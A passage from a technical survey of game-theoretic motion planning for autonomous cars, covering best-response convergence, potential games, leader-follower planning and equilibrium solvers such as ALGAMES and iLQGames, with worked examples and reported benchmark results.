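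Speed limits would keep the speeds bounded, but the process still would not settle. If both drivers must stay between 20 and 40, driver 2 ends up alternating between 30 and 40, even though the equilibrium lies within the limits.

The slopes of the two best responses explain the difference. Let $a_1$ be the amount by which driver 1's best response changes when driver 2's speed rises by one, and let $a_2$ be the same for driver 2. In this example $a_i=k_i/(1+k_i)$. One round multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by $a_1a_2$, so taking turns converges when

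$$|a_1a_2|<1.$$

The product of the slopes is $0.5\times 0.5=0.25$ in the first game and $0.5\times(-4)=-2$ in the second. Two drivers who both want to match speeds always converge, because each slope is between 0 and 1. With $k_1=1$, the process fails to converge once $k_2$ falls below $-2/3$. Below $-1$, driver 2 has no best response unless there is a speed limit, because driver 2's cost keeps falling as the speeds move apart.

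When best responses are curved, their slopes at the equilibrium determine whether drivers who start nearby converge to it. Two drivers converge from any start if the product of their slopes stays below some fixed number less than 1 in absolute value everywhere. With more than two drivers, it is enough that, for each driver, the absolute slopes of their best response to every other driver's action add up to less than 1.

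These conditions are hard to check for real traffic, where best responses can also jump, for example when a driver switches from merging ahead to merging behind. Le Cleac'h and colleagues say that the convergence of iterative best response is not well understood. A game can have an equilibrium even when best responses fail to converge to it. In the second game, driver 2's first move would reach the equilibrium speed if it went only a third of the way to the best response.

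### Potential games

In some games the drivers' separate changes all push one shared quantity in the same direction, and then best responses cannot go round in circles. For the first speed game that quantity is

$$\Phi(x_1,x_2)=(x_1-20)^2+(x_2-30)^2+(x_1-x_2)^2.$$

If driver 1 changes speed while driver 2 does not, the middle term stays the same, and the other two make up driver 1's cost. The change in $\Phi$ therefore equals the change in driver 1's cost, and the same holds for driver 2. A game with such a function, called a potential, is a potential game. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley set out the general theory in 1996. If players maximize utility instead of minimizing cost, the signs reverse and players raise the potential instead of lowering it.

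In the table above, $\Phi$ falls from 100 to 37.5, 33.59 and 33.35, approaching its minimum of 33.33 at the equilibrium. The equilibrium is inefficient because $\Phi$ includes the speed difference once, while the drivers' total cost includes it twice, once for each driver. Drivers who each minimize their own cost therefore end up at the minimum of $\Phi$ rather than the minimum of the total cost.

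The same construction works for a large family of driving costs. Suppose each driver's cost consists of an own term and pairwise terms,

$$J_i=S_i(s_i)+\sum_{j\neq i}P_{ij}(s_i,s_j),$$

and that the pairwise terms are symmetric, so $P_{ij}(s_i,s_j)=P_{ji}(s_j,s_i)$: whatever drivers $i$ and $j$ lose by being too close, they lose equally. Define

$$\Phi=\sum_i S_i(s_i)+\sum_{i<j}P_{ij}(s_i,s_j).$$

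Let driver $i$ alone switch from $s_i$ to $s_i'$. Every term that does not contain driver $i$'s plan stays the same and cancels, which leaves

$$\Phi(s_i',s_{-i})-\Phi(s_i,s_{-i})=S_i(s_i')-S_i(s_i)+\sum_{j\neq i}\big[P_{ij}(s_i',s_j)-P_{ij}(s_i,s_j)\big].$$

This is exactly the change in $J_i$. Symmetry matters because $\Phi$ includes each pair's term only once, and that term has to match the one in each driver's objective.

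If each driver has finitely many plans, best responses converge to an equilibrium. Every change that helps a driver lowers $\Phi$, so the drivers can never return to a set of plans they have left. There are only finitely many sets of plans, so the changes must stop, and they stop only when no driver can improve. This also proves that a pure equilibrium exists, because no driver can improve by changing plans when $\Phi$ is at its lowest.

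With continuous choices, drivers can keep improving forever by ever smaller amounts. Liu, Kolmanovsky and colleagues (2022), in *Potential Game-Based Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving*, therefore let a driver change plans only if the gain is at least $\varepsilon$. Each change then lowers $\Phi$ by at least $\varepsilon$, and since $\Phi$ cannot fall below its minimum, the process stops at an ε-equilibrium after finitely many changes. In the speed game with $\varepsilon=0.1$, the upper bound is 666 changes, but the drivers stop after five.

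### Which driving motives break the symmetry?

Best responses can often still lead to an equilibrium when drivers differ in caution. Multiplying a driver's whole cost by a positive number doesn't change that driver's best response. If $k_1=1$ and $k_2=3$, dividing driver 2's cost by 3 makes the pairwise terms match, and the rescaled game has a potential. The original is called a weighted potential game. Rescaling works as long as each driver is equally cautious towards all the others.

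Rescaling cannot help when one driver wants what the other wants to avoid, as in the second speed game, because multiplying $-0.8$ by a positive number cannot give 1. Racing drivers who block or chase one another have opposed motives like these, as do drivers who want to be in front for its own sake, since only one of two cars can be in front.

Priority rules can break the symmetry too. Suppose three cars reach a junction where each must give way to the car on its right. Each driver gives more weight to a conflict with the car on the right than that car's driver does. Rescaling the drivers' weights to even out the first two pairs makes the third pair more unequal, because the priorities run in a circle.

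Following is also lopsided, because the driver behind watches the gap while the driver in front may hardly think about it. If the driver in front ignores the gap completely, no rescaling gives the game a potential. Best responses still converge at once, because the driver in front picks a speed and the driver behind responds to it. A potential guarantees that best responses converge, but they can also converge without one.

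*Game Projection and Robustness for Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving (2023)* extends the potential-game approach to games that do not meet its conditions. It also derives a robustness margin, which is how far the other drivers' real cost functions can differ from the assumed ones before the computed solution stops being optimal. The margin is useful because a planner has to guess those cost functions, and assuming they are symmetric is convenient but may be inaccurate.

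### Two planners that use a potential

Liu and colleagues gave each car a cost for missing its preferred speed and a symmetric penalty for coming close to others. They compared two ways of finding an equilibrium at a junction with five cars. In the first, the cars take turns choosing best responses, while the second searches directly for the plans with the lowest potential, which replaces many optimisations with one. Each method drove one car through 5,000 random situations for each type of surrounding traffic, choosing accelerations from a continuous range.

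| Behaviour of the other cars | Collisions, taking turns | Collisions, minimising the potential |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the equilibrium | 0 | 0 |
| Keep a constant speed | 61 | 0 |
| Accelerate at random | 106 | 14 |

Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to the game having several equilibria. Taking turns may stop at any of them, including ones that are risky if the other cars don't cooperate, while the direct search looks for the one with the lowest potential. The direct search was safer but drove more slowly. Among constant-speed cars, it averaged 3.21 metres per second against 3.70 for taking turns, with a preferred speed of 5. It took 0.07 seconds on average to compute each decision, against 0.24 for taking turns. The longest turn-taking calculation lasted 0.93 seconds, too long for a planner that decides every half second.

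They recommend the direct search partly because they see the potential as a "social cost" that takes every driver into account. That is only roughly right, because in the speed game the potential is lowest at the equilibrium with a cost of 44.4, not at the pair of speeds with a cost of 40.

In a further test with a finite list of accelerations, Liu and colleagues compared the potential-game planner with a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Neither collided when the other cars followed the equilibrium. When the others kept a constant speed, the learned policy collided in 2,403 of 5,000 situations and the planner in none. The learned policy had trained only with cars that react to danger, so this result reflects its training traffic more than reinforcement learning in general.

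In the highway game of Käfer and colleagues, the cars affect each other only through the safety rules, so the sum of their costs is a potential. The permitted joint plan with the lowest total cost is a generalized Nash equilibrium.

Käfer and colleagues' planner computes each car's best response in turn, holding the other cars' paths fixed. It lists the safe gaps in each lane at each moment, links each gap to those the car could reach at the next moment, and looks for the best route through this network. Each gap is a convex set of positions and speeds, so the method is called a graph of convex sets. Finding the exact best route is hard in general, so the planner solves an easier version in which the car may split itself between several routes. If the solution uses only one route, it is an exact best response. Käfer and colleagues observed this in their simulations but could not guarantee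 it. They prove that if every response comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best one, then in the long run no car can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by switching.

In the main test, two of six cars had to leave a lane that was ending. The planner settled after two rounds, but the calculation took 297 seconds for about nine seconds of driving. The potential also fell from round to round in 100 random scenes with four cars. Both results support the theory, though at this speed the planner is a way of studying traffic and could not drive a car. (The Newton-type solvers of the next section avoid solving a full planning problem for every turn.)

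Käfer and colleagues point out that the equilibrium they reach can depend on the starting plans and the order of the turns. The arrival-time merge from the previous section is an extreme case because it has infinitely many equilibria, and drivers who start at any of them stay there. For example, they stay at arrivals of 4 and 6 seconds, where the total cost is 2, but also at arrivals of 3 and 5 seconds, where it is 4.

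### Leaders and followers

A Stackelberg game, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, settles who adapts to whom by assumption. One player, the leader, commits to a plan. The other, the follower, sees it and chooses a best response. The leader knows this and solves

$$\min_{s_L}\;J_L\big(s_L,\,BR_F(s_L)\big).$$

If driver 1 leads in the first speed game, driver 2 responds with $15+0.5x_1$, so driver 1 minimises $(x_1-20)^2+(0.5x_1-15)^2$. Driver 1 then chooses 22 and driver 2 chooses 26. Driver 1's cost falls from 22.2 to 20, and driver 2's rises from 22.2 to 32. This is not a Nash equilibrium, because driver 1's best response to 26 would be 23. Driver 1 does better at 22 because driver 2 slows down by half a metre per second for each metre per second that driver 1 slows down.

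The leader's advantage lasts only while the drivers agree on who leads. If both drive as leaders, they choose 22 and 28, and each has a loss of 40. If both drive as followers, each responding to the speed it expects a leader to choose, they choose 24 and 26, which happens to be the pair with the lowest total loss. Two followers do worse at a junction.

Kataria, Yan and Liu (2026), in *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving*, tested two controllers on one-tenth-scale cars crossing a junction. One minimised a potential to find a Nash equilibrium, and the other solved the Stackelberg game. Under the Stackelberg controller, a leader crossed while a follower waited, two followers both stopped, and two leaders crashed. A leader would still yield if it predicted a high collision cost, for instance when the other car kept a constant speed. Under the Nash controller,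 two cars in identical positions both yielded and stayed where they were. Starting one car 1 metre from the junction and the other 1.2 metres away was enough to settle which went first.

The two-leader conflict may have been unsafe even in simulation, which followed points rather than car bodies. Kataria and colleagues say it ended safely there, and blame noisy estimates of position and speed for the crash on the real cars. Their own results make this doubtful, because they report that the centres of the two simulated cars came within 2.3 centimetres of each other, which would be a collision even at one-tenth scale.

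### Influencing human drivers

The best-known use of the leader-follower idea in driving is Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*. Sadigh and colleagues replaced predict-then-plan with a car that plans through the human's reaction. They first estimated a reward function for human drivers with inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from observed behaviour to the rewards that would explain it. The car then solves the nested problem

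$$\max_{u_A} R_A\big(x_0,u_A,u_H^*(x_0,u_A)\big),\qquad u_H^*(x_0,u_A)=\arg\max_{u_H}R_H(x_0,u_A,u_H),$$

where $x_0$ is the present state, $u_A$ and $u_H$ are the controls of the automated car and the human, and $R_A$ and $R_H$ are their rewards.

Nobody programmed the car to send signals, but its planned actions served as signals. It merged in front of a human driver to make them slow down, blocked two lanes to move them into a third, and backed up slightly at a junction to get them to go first. A study with human participants suggested that the car could bring about the changes it planned for. In a longer version of the work, *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (2018), Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues found that such a car was more efficient than one that treated the person as a moving obstacle. They also had the car probe the driver, for example by inching into a junction to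 see whether the other car would let it through. In the National Academies' *Frontiers of Engineering* (2020), Sadigh describes the method as an approximate solution to a game in which the two drivers influence each other.

The approximation makes the automated car the leader, but the human may not accept the role of follower. Le Cleac'h and colleagues describe a clear failure. Suppose each driver's cost depends only on their own path, a shared constraint rules out collisions, and both drivers use open-loop strategies. The leader can then ignore the constraint, because the follower has to satisfy it. In the arrival-time merge, the leader arrives at the preferred time of 5 seconds at no cost, and the follower must arrive at 3 or 7 seconds, at a cost of 4. These arrival times are also a generalized Nash equilibrium, so a planner that tested only the equilibrium condition would accept them.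 But a human who did not know about the leader's commitment, or did not accept it, would have no reason to make way.

This argument applies fully only when the leader's cost function has no collision term. A leader whose cost function penalises near misses, as in the speed game or in the planner of Kataria and colleagues, still relies on the other driver to do part of the avoiding. *A Game-Theoretic Predictive Control Framework with Statistical Collision Avoidance Constraints (2025)* makes this reliance explicit in an overtaking controller. The controller computes the other car's best response to each sideways move, with collision avoidance among that car's constraints, and includes the response in the automated car's own optimisation.

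Fisac and colleagues tested what this reliance does to a planner. In the method of Sadigh and colleagues, the automated car judges a small change to its plan by

$$\frac{dR_A}{du_A}=\frac{\partial R_A}{\partial u_A}+\frac{\partial R_A}{\partial u_H}\,\frac{\partial u_H^*}{\partial u_A}.$$

The last product is the influence term, which measures what the car gains by changing what the human does. Without it, each driver takes the other's plan as given, and the calculation becomes iterative best response. Fisac and colleagues simulated a merge in which the automated car began behind a human-driven car in the next lane. With the influence term, the automated car tried to merge before it had overtaken the other car, and they collided. Without the term, it overtook first and merged safely. In other scenes the term made no difference.

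Fisac and colleagues kept a leader in their long-range planner, but the human responds at each half-second step to the automated car's current action, so the planner doesn't assume the human knows the car's whole future path. The modeled human chooses better actions more often, but not always. When Fisac and colleagues lowered the planner's confidence in this model far enough, the automated car stopped overtaking and stayed behind. *Planning Persuasive Trajectories (2025)* lets the human switch between leading and following in response to what the automated car does, and the car plans for both possibilities. In a simulated junction, the car could influence the human's intention without giving up safety, but the simulated human was built on the same assumptions as the planner.

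## How do solvers compute an equilibrium for several cars?

Many equilibrium solvers for driving compute all the cars' plans at once from the conditions those plans must meet at an equilibrium, which avoids the repeated planning of iterative best response. The automated car computes plans for itself and all the nearby cars this way, then follows its own.

A solver of this kind needs four inputs:

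- a model of the dynamics of each vehicle;
- a cost for every car, including those driven by other people;
- the constraints, such as minimum distances between cars, road edges and limits on acceleration;
- a starting guess at everyone's plan.

The other drivers' cost functions are the hardest input to supply. Le Cleac'h and colleagues assume that the car has fairly good estimates of them, perhaps inferred from how the other cars have moved. The starting guess also matters because the solver improves it step by step and usually ends at a nearby solution.

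### ALGAMES step by step

ALGAMES, the solver that Le Cleac'h and colleagues built, looks for a generalized Nash equilibrium in open-loop strategies. Let $X$ be the states of all the cars at every future time step, $U_i$ the controls of car $i$, and $U$ the controls of all the cars. The vehicle dynamics take the form $D(X,U)=0$ and the other constraints the form $C(X,U)\le 0$. Each car then has its own problem:

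$$\min_{X,\,U_i} J_i(X,U_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad D(X,U)=0,\quad C(X,U)\le 0.$$

The problems are linked because every car's controls help to determine $X$, and because a collision constraint involves two cars.

ALGAMES first moves the constraints into the costs. The result is an augmented Lagrangian for each car:

$$L_i=J_i+\mu_i^{\top}D+\lambda^{\top}C+\tfrac12\sum_k\rho_k\,C_k^2.$$

The multipliers $\mu_i$ and $\lambda$ set the penalty per unit of violation for the dynamics and the other constraints. The last sum also penalizes the square of each violation, with weight $\rho_k$. It leaves out any constraint that the cars satisfy with a margin and whose multiplier is zero.

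If car $i$'s plan is a best response, no small change to it lowers $L_i$, so the gradient of $L_i$ with respect to $X$ and $U_i$ is zero. ALGAMES stacks these conditions for all $N$ cars, together with the dynamics, into one system of equations:

$$G(y)=\big(\nabla L_1,\dots,\nabla L_N,\,D\big)=0,\qquad y=(X,U,\mu).$$

It solves the system with Newton's method, which replaces the equations with a linear approximation at the current guess and jumps to the solution of that approximation. With $H$ as the matrix of derivatives of $G$, the jump is $\delta y=-H^{-1}G$. A full jump can overshoot, so a line search shortens it to $\alpha\,\delta y$, starting from $\alpha=1$, until the total error in the equations falls by enough:

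$$\|G(y+\alpha\,\delta y)\|_1<(1-\alpha\beta)\,\|G(y)\|_1,$$

where $\beta$ is a constant between 0 and ½.

When Newton's method has settled, ALGAMES updates the multipliers and raises the penalties:

$$\lambda_k\leftarrow\max(0,\;\lambda_k+\rho_kC_k),\qquad \rho_k\leftarrow\gamma\rho_k.$$

The solver then runs Newton's method again from the current plans and repeats the cycle until the plans meet the constraints closely enough. Le Cleac'h and colleagues used a starting penalty of 1 and $\gamma=10$ in all their experiments.

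The arrival-time merge, with its preferred time of 5 seconds, squared costs and 2-second gap, shows the updates at work. Suppose the starting guess has the ramp car slightly ahead, so the constraint is $C=2-(t_2-t_1)\le 0$, where $t_1$ is the ramp car's arrival time. Setting the two gradients to zero gives

$$2(t_1-5)+(\lambda+\rho C)=0,\qquad 2(t_2-5)-(\lambda+\rho C)=0.$$

These equations are linear, so one Newton step solves them in each round.

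| Round | $\lambda$ | $\rho$ | Ramp car arrives | Main-road car arrives | Shortfall in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 4.500 | 5.500 | 1 s |
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 4.045 | 5.955 | 0.09 s |
| 3 | 1.909 | 100 | 4.000 | 6.000 | 0.0009 s |

This game has infinitely many equilibria, and the method reaches the even one because both cars share the same multiplier. An initial guess with the main-road car ahead would lead to the same times with the cars in the opposite order.

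### Replanning as the scene changes

The automated car follows only the start of each open-loop plan before solving the game again, an approach called model predictive control.

In an earlier, 2020 version of the paper, Le Cleac'h and colleagues tested whether replanning can make up for a wrong estimate of someone's intentions. A simulated car approached a pedestrian who ignored traffic and walked much more slowly than the car assumed. In the first plan, the car crossed just behind the pedestrian without slowing. As the car replanned, it slowed sharply and moved to the right, although it never corrected its estimate of the pedestrian's goal.

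A moving car needs every new plan on time, so a solver's slowest updates matter most. In 100 simulated three-car merges with noisy motion, ALGAMES updated a three-second plan 69 times a second on average, according to the same 2020 version. The average update took 14 milliseconds, but the standard deviation was 72 milliseconds, so some updates took many times longer than average.

### iLQGames and feedback strategies

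ALGAMES is usually compared with iLQGames, a solver presented in *Efficient Iterative Linear-Quadratic Approximations for Nonlinear Multi-Player General-Sum Differential Games* (Fridovich-Keil, Ratner and colleagues, 2019). iLQGames builds on a standard method for controlling a single robot and relies on the fact that games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs are easy to solve. The speed-matching game of the previous section is a one-step example of such a game. Its best responses are straight lines, and solving two linear equations gives the point where they cross.

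iLQGames starts with a policy for each player and repeats four operations:

1. Simulate the policies to get a path for every player.
2. Approximate the dynamics near that path with linear equations and each player's cost with a quadratic one.
3. Solve the resulting linear-quadratic game exactly, working backwards from the last time step.
4. Move each policy a small way towards the new solution.

The policies have the form

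$$u_i=\hat u_i-P_i\,(x-\hat x)-\eta\,\alpha_i,$$

where $\hat x$ and $\hat u_i$ are the state and control on the current path. The matrix $P_i$ specifies how player $i$ reacts when the scene departs from that path, for example by braking if another car is further forward than expected. ALGAMES has no equivalent of $P_i$, and its cars react only by replanning.

The vector $\alpha_i$ shifts the planned control, and the step size $\eta$ limits the shift. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues found that with a full step, the new path often lay too far from the old one for the approximations to hold, and the method diverged, so they used a small fixed step, such as 0.01. In single-robot planning, an algorithm can choose the step by checking that the cost falls, but in a game one player's cost may have to rise as another's falls.

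iLQGames (2019) solved a simulated junction with two cars and a pedestrian from scratch in under 0.25 seconds on a 2017 laptop. A small wheeled robot also used it to replan every quarter of a second in a room with two people walking about, and each calculation took less than 50 milliseconds. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues then ran the solver from 500 random starting guesses in a game where three people change places in a narrow hallway. Only six runs failed to converge, but another five converged to paths that brought people within half a metre of each other, although the cost function penalised distances below one metre.

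iLQGames can settle on policies that are not an equilibrium of the original game. They are an exact equilibrium of the last linear-quadratic approximation, which leaves out some of the ways in which one player's controls affect another's costs. *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Driver Interactions*, which uses the same kind of scheme in a driving simulator, accordingly calls the output a "candidate" equilibrium.

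### Comparing the two solvers

Le Cleac'h and colleagues timed both solvers on a ramp merge and a junction, with a five-second horizon and 100 runs per entry. The figures come from the 2020 version of their paper and show the mean solve time in milliseconds, plus or minus one standard deviation.

| Scene | Players | ALGAMES | iLQGames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp merge | 2 | 38 ± 10 | 104 ± 23 |
| Ramp merge | 3 | 89 ± 14 | 197 ± 15 |
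| Ramp merge | 4 | 860 ± 251 | 705 ± 209 |
| Junction | 2 | 50 ± 11 | 752 ± 168 |
| Junction | 3 | 116 ± 22 | 362 ± 93 |
| Junction | 4 | 509 ± 33 | 1,905 ± 498 |

ALGAMES was faster than iLQGames except in the four-car merge, partly because of how the two methods treat collisions. The original iLQGames has no hard constraints, so Le Cleac'h and colleagues gave it a fixed penalty for breaking them. In the arrival-time merge, a penalty alone would need a weight of about 2,000 to bring the gap within a thousandth of a second of the required value, but with a multiplier a weight of 100 was enough. Heavy penalties slow iLQGames down, and Le Cleac'h and colleagues had to use a weight ten times larger in the two-player and four-player junctions than in the merges. The comparison favours ALGAMES because it measures how quickly each method satisfies constraints, which iLQGames was not designed to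 do. iLQGames also produces policies, which are harder to compute than fixed plans.

Le Cleac'h and colleagues tested the reliability of ALGAMES (2020) by solving a three-car merge 1,000 times, shifting the starting positions by up to a metre and slightly varying the speeds and headings. ALGAMES met its tolerances in 99.5 per cent of runs and finished within 0.2 seconds in 96 per cent. It took 110 milliseconds on average, compared with 350 for iLQGames (2020), but failed in five runs, compared with three for iLQGames. Its failures typically came from the starting guess, in which every car rolled on without braking or steering. Sometimes this guess had the car behind driving through the car in front, and the solver could not separate them. Le Cleac'h and colleagues suggest trying several random guesses in parallel.

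The 2021 version of the paper added a test of whether solving the game helps a car to merge. Predict-then-plan cars can get stuck when every route looks unsafe, which Trautman and Krause called the "frozen robot" problem in 2010. Le Cleac'h and colleagues simulated a ramp car joining a line of three cars from 100 slightly different starting positions. With a comparison planner that assumed the other cars would go straight at a constant speed, the merging car froze in 85 per cent of runs and had to let all the others pass. With ALGAMES, it merged into second or third place in 96 per cent of runs.

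This is good evidence that ignoring reactions can freeze a car in dense traffic, but the comparison planner used a very crude forecast. The cars on the main road also used the same planner as the ramp car, so the test does not measure how often ALGAMES would merge among drivers who refuse to make room.

### When the equations hold but the plans are not best responses

The conditions that ALGAMES solves are first-order conditions: they require the slope of each car's cost to be zero once the constraints are taken into account. Slopes are zero at the bottom of a valley, but also at the top of a hill. Suppose a car approaches a stopped lorry, and its cost for passing at a sideways distance $s$ from the lorry's centre line is

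$$J(s)=0.1s^2+\frac{1}{1+s^2}.$$

The first term keeps the car near its lane, and the second penalises closeness to the lorry. The slope is zero at $s=0$, where the car heads for the middle of the lorry and the cost is 1. The best choices are about 1.5 metres to either side, where the cost is about 0.53. Newton's method solves only for a zero slope, so it can converge to the wrong point. From $s=0.1$, it steps to about −0.005 and then converges to $s=0$, the worst choice nearby.

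In a game with many variables, such a point is often a saddle, where the cost rises in some directions and falls in others. Zhang and Tsiotras (2026), in *Inertia-Corrected Newton Method For Generalized Nash Equilibria in Dynamic Games*, built a solver that tests for this. It checks whether each car's cost curves upwards in every direction the car can move without breaking its active constraints, meaning the dynamics and the limits it has already reached. For car $i$, the solver forms the matrix

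$$K_i=\begin{bmatrix}H_i & A_i^{\top}\\ A_i & 0\end{bmatrix},$$

where $H_i$ holds the curvature of the car's Lagrangian in its own variables and $A_i$ the slopes of its active constraints. If the car has $d$ variables and $t$ independent active constraints, the test requires $K_i$ to have exactly $d$ positive eigenvalues, $t$ negative ones and none equal to zero. Counting their signs is much cheaper than computing the eigenvalues. A point that passes for every car is a strict local equilibrium, so no small change of plan helps anyone.

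When the test fails during the search, the solver adds just enough curvature to pass it before taking the next Newton step. In the lorry example, the curvature at $s=0.1$ is about −1.7. Raising it to 1 would send the next point to 0.28, away from the lorry's centre. Zhang and Tsiotras prove that the correction pushes the solver away from saddles when the cars affect each other weakly enough. The proof doesn't cover the hardest traffic, where the cars affect each other strongly.

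In simulated merges with two to eight cars, the uncorrected method often stopped at points that failed the test, and the corrected method did so much less often. When Zhang and Tsiotras also allowed up to ten random starting guesses, the solver found a point that passed the test in every merge with two to seven cars and in 98 per cent of those with eight. In these 2026 tests, run on a desktop computer, it was faster than both ALGAMES and iLQGames for every number of cars. It also planned for four miniature racing cars on a real track, typically in under 130 milliseconds.

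### Searching through possible plans

Gradient-based solvers search only near their starting guess, while other solvers search more widely. *Effective Game-Theoretic Motion Planning via Nested Search* (Engle, Zhitnikov and colleagues, 2025) gives each car a finite graph of possible motions. Each node is a position, heading, speed and steering angle, and each link is a one-second movement that the car can physically make. The paper's algorithm, Game-Theoretic Nested Search, runs one search inside another.

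The outer search builds joint plans for all the cars, one second at a time, and first extends the plan that ranks best on a global cost. The user specifies this cost, such as a weighted sum of the cars' costs. Each time the outer search extends a plan, the inner search takes each car in turn and looks for a lower-cost path for it while holding the other cars' paths fixed. If it finds one, the algorithm discards the joint plan and all its possible extensions.

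Discarding the whole branch is safe because the inner search compares a car's path only with alternatives that take the same number of steps and end in the same state. If a car could improve the first three seconds of a plan this way, it could make the same improvement in any longer version of the plan and then continue as before, so no longer version would be an equilibrium either. Engle and colleagues use this to prove that their algorithm finds the equilibrium with the lowest global cost on the graph.

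The guarantee compares a car's plan only with other ways of reaching the same spot at the same moment and speed. For a car that waits behind another, it therefore ignores the option of going first and ending up further along the road. The proof also has a weak point, because the algorithm keeps only the best-scoring plan that reaches each joint state, while whether a plan can be extended into an equilibrium depends on its whole history. The algorithm might drop a worse-scoring plan that was the only one with a valid continuation.

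Engle and colleagues ran the algorithm on junctions, a three-car merge, overtaking into oncoming traffic, and a racetrack. Their 2025 timings, on an Intel i9 laptop, vary widely. In an open area with goals at a distance of 7, the algorithm took 3.3 seconds for two cars and 396 for three. With goals at a distance of 9, it took 0.05 and 3.7 seconds. Computing the graph beforehand took several hours for the overtaking scene, although the same graph can be reused in many situations. The algorithm is too slow, and its running time too variable, to steer a car, but it can find passing orders that a local solver would miss.

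*Search-Based Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning Using Game Theory* (Panahandeh, Pirani and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler search that gives up some accuracy to run faster. Each road user chooses among a few directions for the next step only. The planner puts the costs in a table and checks every cell, as in the Go-or-Yield merge, while a separate rule sets the automated car's speed. Planning took 1.01 seconds on average over ten simulated runs of a junction with two cars and a pedestrian, and about 3 seconds with five road users. The traffic scene lasted about 5 seconds. The planner also guided a shuttle bus past a parked car that pulled out in front of it. Because the planner considers only pure strategies, it may find no equilibrium, a case the paper leaves to future work.

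In the same tests, a planner from the iLQGames family took 178 seconds, hundreds of times longer than the quarter of a second that Fridovich-Keil and colleagues reported for a similar junction in 2019. The 178 seconds appears to cover planning for the whole scene, and the software and cost functions may also differ. Timings from different papers therefore don't reliably show which solver is faster.

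The 2026 planner by Naidja and colleagues uses particle swarm optimisation to minimise the two cars' total exploitability. Each "particle" is a complete pair of plans, with a path and a speed profile for each car. In every round, a particle moves partly in its previous direction, partly towards the best pair it has found and partly towards the best pair any particle has found. The method doesn't use the slopes of the cost functions, so the costs can have jumps or corners. However, the swarm is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium.

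Over 100 runs per setting, the solver took 20 milliseconds on average with 50 sampled strategies per car and 49 milliseconds with 160. In the trial with the Renault Zoé, both cars were turning left. The Zoé slowed to about 2 metres per second and crossed after the human driver in one situation, and crossed first in the other. The trial shows that the method works on a real car, but it had too few runs to measure safety. The planner handles only two players, and Naidja and colleagues expect the search to become much harder with more players.

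### Why more cars cost so much more

The main computation in ALGAMES is the Newton step, which takes time proportional to the number of time steps and the cube of the number of cars. Doubling the number of cars should therefore make each Newton step take about eight times as long. Going from three cars to four should make a step take about 2.4 times as long, but the solve time for the ramp merge rose almost tenfold. Crowded scenes also take more Newton steps, and the number of possible collisions grows with the number of pairs of cars. In the simulations by Zhang and Tsiotras, two cars had 80 collision constraints over the horizon, and eight cars had 2,240.

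Searches over graphs or tables grow even faster with the number of cars. In the open area that Engle and colleagues used, a car has about seven possible moves from a typical state. Two cars have about 47 joint moves, and three have about 320.

Recent work tries to reduce this computation by using the structure of driving games. *PDO-Split* (2026) notes that Newton methods repeatedly solve equations for the full game, and instead exploits games that are close to potential games. *Real-Time Solution-Seeking for Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving via Time-Distributed Iterations* (Liu and Liu, 2026) also uses a potential game, but spreads the Newton steps over successive moments of driving instead of finishing the calculation each time. Even so, *Game-Theoretic Control with Constrained Potential Surgery* (Zhang and Tsiotras, 2026) describes controlling more than about four players in a fast-moving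 task as still infeasible.

Faster code cannot entirely remove the difficulty. Le Cleac'h and colleagues cite a result by Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, published in full in 2009, about one-shot games, in which each player chooses once from a finite list. Daskalakis and his coauthors proved that a fast method for computing an equilibrium in every such game would also quickly solve every problem in a class called PPAD, including many that computer scientists believe have no fast general solution.

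This result concerns the worst case as games grow, so it does not rule out solving a three-car merge quickly. It explains why none of the fast solvers is guaranteed to find an equilibrium in every scene. Newton's method has a weaker guarantee, called local convergence, that it will reach a well-behaved equilibrium if the starting guess is close enough, but nobody can tell in advance whether a guess is close enough.

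### Checking a candidate

Checking a solver's answer is easier than finding it, because the definition of a Nash equilibrium turns into one ordinary planning problem per car. For each car $i$, hold the other plans fixed, find the car's cheapest permitted plan and compute its exploitability:

$$\varepsilon_i=J_i(U_i,U_{-i})-\min_{U_i'}J_i(U_i',U_{-i}).$$

Here $U_i'$ stands for any permitted plan, and the largest $\varepsilon_i$ measures how far the candidate is from an exact equilibrium. The problems are independent, so a computer can solve them in parallel.

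This check can catch errors that the slope and curvature tests miss. In the earlier local equilibrium, for example, the ramp driver waited until 10 seconds but could have merged at 5. With squared costs, solving that driver's whole problem shows a gain of 25 from merging earlier.

A car's planning problem can have several local optima, so the check should start from different kinds of plan, such as merging ahead and merging behind. Any gain it finds rules out an exact equilibrium, but finding none confirms one only if the search was complete.

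If the candidate equilibrium is a set of policies, the check must hold the other cars' policies fixed, not their paths. The tested car then faces a Markov decision process in which the other cars are part of the environment.

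## What happens when a traffic scene has several equilibria?

A solver returns one equilibrium, but the driver in the next lane may be following another equilibrium of the same game. This mismatch can cause a crash or leave both cars stuck yielding to each other. Whether it happens depends on which equilibria the scene has and how the drivers choose among them.

### Different passing orders

Some equilibria are isolated, meaning no other equilibrium is close by. Moving from one to another requires a different manoeuvre, usually a different passing order. Le Cleac'h and colleagues ran ALGAMES on one two-car merge from 20 random sets of starting trajectories, and every run ended in one of two solutions, which differed in which car merged first.

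The number of isolated equilibria grows quickly with the number of players. In *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games*, Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2020) simulated a robot and people crossing an open space to reach their goals. With two players, there were two kinds of equilibrium, and whoever passed first had a slightly lower cost. With three players, there were eight. Six of these corresponded to the different orders in which the players could pass one at a time. In the other two, the players circled each other at almost constant speed, either clockwise or anticlockwise, and everyone's costs were lowest. So even if all three players looked for the equilibrium that was best for everyone, they would still have to agree on a direction.

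These separate solutions arise because collision costs are non-convex. In the speed-matching game, which has no collision cost, each driver's best response is a straight line, and two straight lines can only cross once, never cross, or coincide. Le Cleac'h and colleagues show that open-loop games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs likewise have no equilibrium, one equilibrium, or a continuous set of them. A collision cost makes the best responses curved, so they can cross several times.

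### Different shares of the delay

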